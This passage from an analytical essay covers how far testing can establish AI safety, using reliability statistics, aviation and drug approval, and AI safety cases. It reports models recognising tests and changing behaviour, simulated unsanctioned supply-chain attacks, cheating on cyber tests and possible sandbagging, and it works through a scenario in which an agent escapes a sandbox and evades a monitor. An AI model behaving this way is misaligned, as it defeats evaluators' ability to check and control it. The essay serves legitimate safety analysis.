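because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. A claim of less than one failure in a million needs about 3 million clean tests, and a service that answers 100 million questions a day could be very close to that limit and still fail nearly 100 times a day.

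Aircraft designers have much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most often quoted one as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They thought this was reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years. But nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets this target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

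Correcting faults as they appear isn't enough. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

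They also worked out what an observer with no other information should expect after t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without one, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through the next million. Confidence about the next million hours must therefore come from something other than the test.

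A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If all n products of a method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, again assuming no other information. If a company's first ten models all turned out to be safe, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. The formula assumes that the eleventh is like the others, but AI developers usually want it to be more capable.

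Computers are now fast enough for engineers to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their follow-up paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is right. AI developers can run millions of test prompts, but they usually need another program to judge the answers. If this judge misses nine failures in ten, 3 million tests with no reported failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 100,000. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal those failures.

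### Tests that differ from use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests come from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose a system always fails in one situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 cases in the test mix. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 tests will include no example of it. If distribution shift makes this situation 1 in 100 cases in real use, the system will fail at least ten times as often as the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the rule gives for 3,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

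Longer tasks can cause such a shift. If a model takes a harmful action in one step out of 10,000, a ten-step task goes wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time and a thousand-step task about 9.5 per cent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

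### Models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Clean results from the official test, however many there were, would have been no evidence of how the cars behaved on the road.

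Language models can recognise tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. These models are now old. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. OpenAI has published examples of written reasoning in which a model considered whether anyone was monitoring it.

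Recognizing a test matters if it changes what a model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence of this in 2025, when models took fewer covert actions if they reasoned that the situation was a test than if they didn't.

Suppose a model recognises 99 tests in 100 and always behaves well in those. Out of 3,000 clean tests, only 30 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in those cases is therefore about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The tester doesn't know which 30 tests count, or even that there are so few.

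Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, for example if it treats attacking a simulated victim as harmless. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Estimating the rates outside a simulation would require a further argument. But AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

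Testing is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. A single attack in a test disproves the claim that a model never attacks.

### How aviation approves software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. It requires more checks when a failure could do more harm. It does not require developers to measure tiny failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that methods for predicting reliability from development data had not given results "in which confidence can be placed".

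For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and either of two speed sensors gives a low reading. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Wheels on the ground | Sensor 1 low | Sensor 2 low | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
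| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in sensor 1, and the bottom two only in sensor 2. For a decision with 20 conditions, this method may need only 21 tests instead of more than a million.

This kind of check reveals little about a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single picture can exercise nearly every line of it. The weights determine the behaviour that matters, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

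Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers must define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system will work, and show that their data represent it. They must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data they used to develop it. This is an approximation argument of the kind that learning theorists try to provide. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it assumes that developers freeze the weights before approval.

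Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's general approach for demanding a tiny probability of failure and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. In 2011 they added that the industry still wasn't collecting data on how well its practices worked, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program has no faults. If engineers are justifiably 90 per cent confident of this, the chance that the program will fail is at most 10 per cent, however long it runs. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini describes expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents as "so often wrong".

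Correct code can also carry out a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software acted on a single sensor's reading, as its designers had specified.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether the software itself must be ultra reliable. A pilot or a backup system can prevent many failures from becoming accidents, and engineers can correct a fault across a fleet once it has appeared in one aircraft.

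AI developers can adopt several of these practices. They can investigate every incident, limit what a system controls, and approve it only for stated conditions. But a general-purpose assistant has no natural operational design domain, because people can ask it to do almost anything.

### How medicine approves drugs

Medicine relies much more on a track record. Since 1962 American law has required controlled studies showing that a new drug works, but the manufacturer doesn't have to explain how. Trials start with a few people and expand if the results are good, and the later ones usually assign patients to treatments at random.

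The 3/n rule also limits what trials can show about rare harm. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug troglitazone in trials before its American approval in 1997, and none had liver failure. That result was consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 800. After approval, far more people took the drug and some died of liver failure, so the manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. Drug regulators accept that trials miss such effects and keep collecting reports after approval.

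AI developers can copy the randomized comparison with current practice, the gradual increase in exposure and the later monitoring used in drug testing. The analogy fails in other respects. A model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested. A drug's formula also stays the same, whereas a new model may have different faults. A drug acts on one patient at a time, but copies of a model share the same faults, so one prompt may exploit all of them at once. The people harmed may never have chosen to use the model.

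### What AI developers now offer as evidence

AISI has encouraged developers to bring their evidence together in safety cases. In 2024 it said it expected these to combine experiments, mathematical arguments, facts about how people will use the system, and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers were skilled and had a reason to try hard.

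The simplest safety case for an AI model is an *inability argument*, which is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. In 2024 AISI thought this was sufficient for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue instead that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI was approaching this point for cyberattacks in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest risk level in its safety framework.

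The same argument relies on tests that a capable model might manipulate. In a hypothetical safety case from Anthropic, developers can't rule out that a model could deliberately do badly on capability tests or undermine monitoring. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. AISI had already said in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, and that researchers didn't know how to state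 its main claim or measure confidence in its arguments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the evidence the company now uses. OpenAI reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. During training, models have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI monitors both a model's actions and its written reasoning. In August, OpenAI also described classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

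Most of this evidence is a record of performance. The classifiers use the model's internal activity, but they can detect a pattern without anyone knowing what it does, so the main reason to trust them is how often they have been right. Written reasoning resembles a mechanism-level account, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's false description of how it adds shows that a model's explanation can be wrong. Nobody has an ideal specification of "aligned behaviour" that a programmer could write down. AISI noted in 2024 that most frontier developers were not using formal or asymptotic proofs.

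OpenAI relies on several layers of protection because it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment. How much safety the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered a system of three programs that vote on each output, where each program fails once in a million runs. With one run per second and independent failures, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If failures can be correlated, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

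Experiments give little support to that assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. An AI model and the model that monitors it may share weaknesses for the same reason, and because they learned from similar data.

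### Matching the support to the claim

The support a system needs depends on what its developer claims.

| Claim | Support it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Usually accurate" | A record on cases like those in use, with a reliable way to check the answers | A high score on an unrelated test |
| "Fails less than once in a million uses" | About 3 million realistic clean tests, or measurements of several safeguards and evidence of how often they fail together | A few thousand clean tests |
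| "Never does X" | An exact definition of X, and a proof or a barrier that rules it out in every permitted situation | Any number of clean tests |
| "Stays safe when more capable" | An argument that doesn't depend on the present level of ability, with new evidence for each new model | The record of a weaker model |

A company might use a program to send customers' emails to the right department, with a clerk forwarding any that go to the wrong one. The program's developer checks 3,000 recent emails and finds 150 errors, an error rate of 5 per cent, give or take about 0.8 points. If the company can tolerate that rate, it has enough evidence to start using the program, provided it repeats the check when its customers or products change. People with any of the four views could accept this, because the task has a right answer that the clerk can recognise and mistakes do little harm.

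Suppose an agent writes and runs code inside an AI company. It does 10,000 tasks a day, and the company wants it to average no more than one escape onto the internet every ten years. Showing this by testing alone would take about 110 million tests without an escape. At an hour per test, 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 15 months, and the result would count only if the agent couldn't tell the tests from real work.

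The company could measure its safeguards separately. Suppose the agent tries to escape in 1 task out of 1,000, the sandbox fails in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 100. If these events are independent, the agent escapes undetected about once every 27 years. But an agent clever enough to break the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses every such escape, an undetected escape will happen about every 100 days.

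Someone who thinks an ideal solution must come first would object that the company is measuring the wrong thing. An agent could do serious damage without leaving the sandbox, for instance by putting a hidden flaw in code that people will use later. To count such failures, the company needs to define what the agent is allowed to do, and a programmer can't compute "what its operators intended". Supporters of proven bounds would start with the sandbox, which has exact rules, and wouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour without a theorem that covers it. Interpretability researchers who hold the stronger view would want to know why the agent tries to escape, since an attempt caused by a misunderstood instruction needs a different remedy from one caused by a hidden goal.

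A reliabilist would give the agent a few restricted tasks and expand its role as its record grew. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes a somewhat similar approach to a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. It treats this setting as low-stakes if the computing environment is secure enough, and so accepts some misaligned outputs. The other three groups would object that the restricted tasks leave out the situations that make wider use dangerous. A reliabilist can answer that each step may be small, which is how engineers have long built trust in successive versions of a machine. This answer holds only if a small increase in ability or access produces a small change in behaviour, and OpenAI's remark about new complexity at each level is a reason to doubt that it does.

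Soares and Cannell would also disagree about what to do if nobody can produce the required evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe three options: keep the system out of use, use it with limited confidence in its safety, or openly set a less demanding requirement, which they regard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. For systems more intelligent than people, Soares's argument points to the first option and Cannell's to the second.
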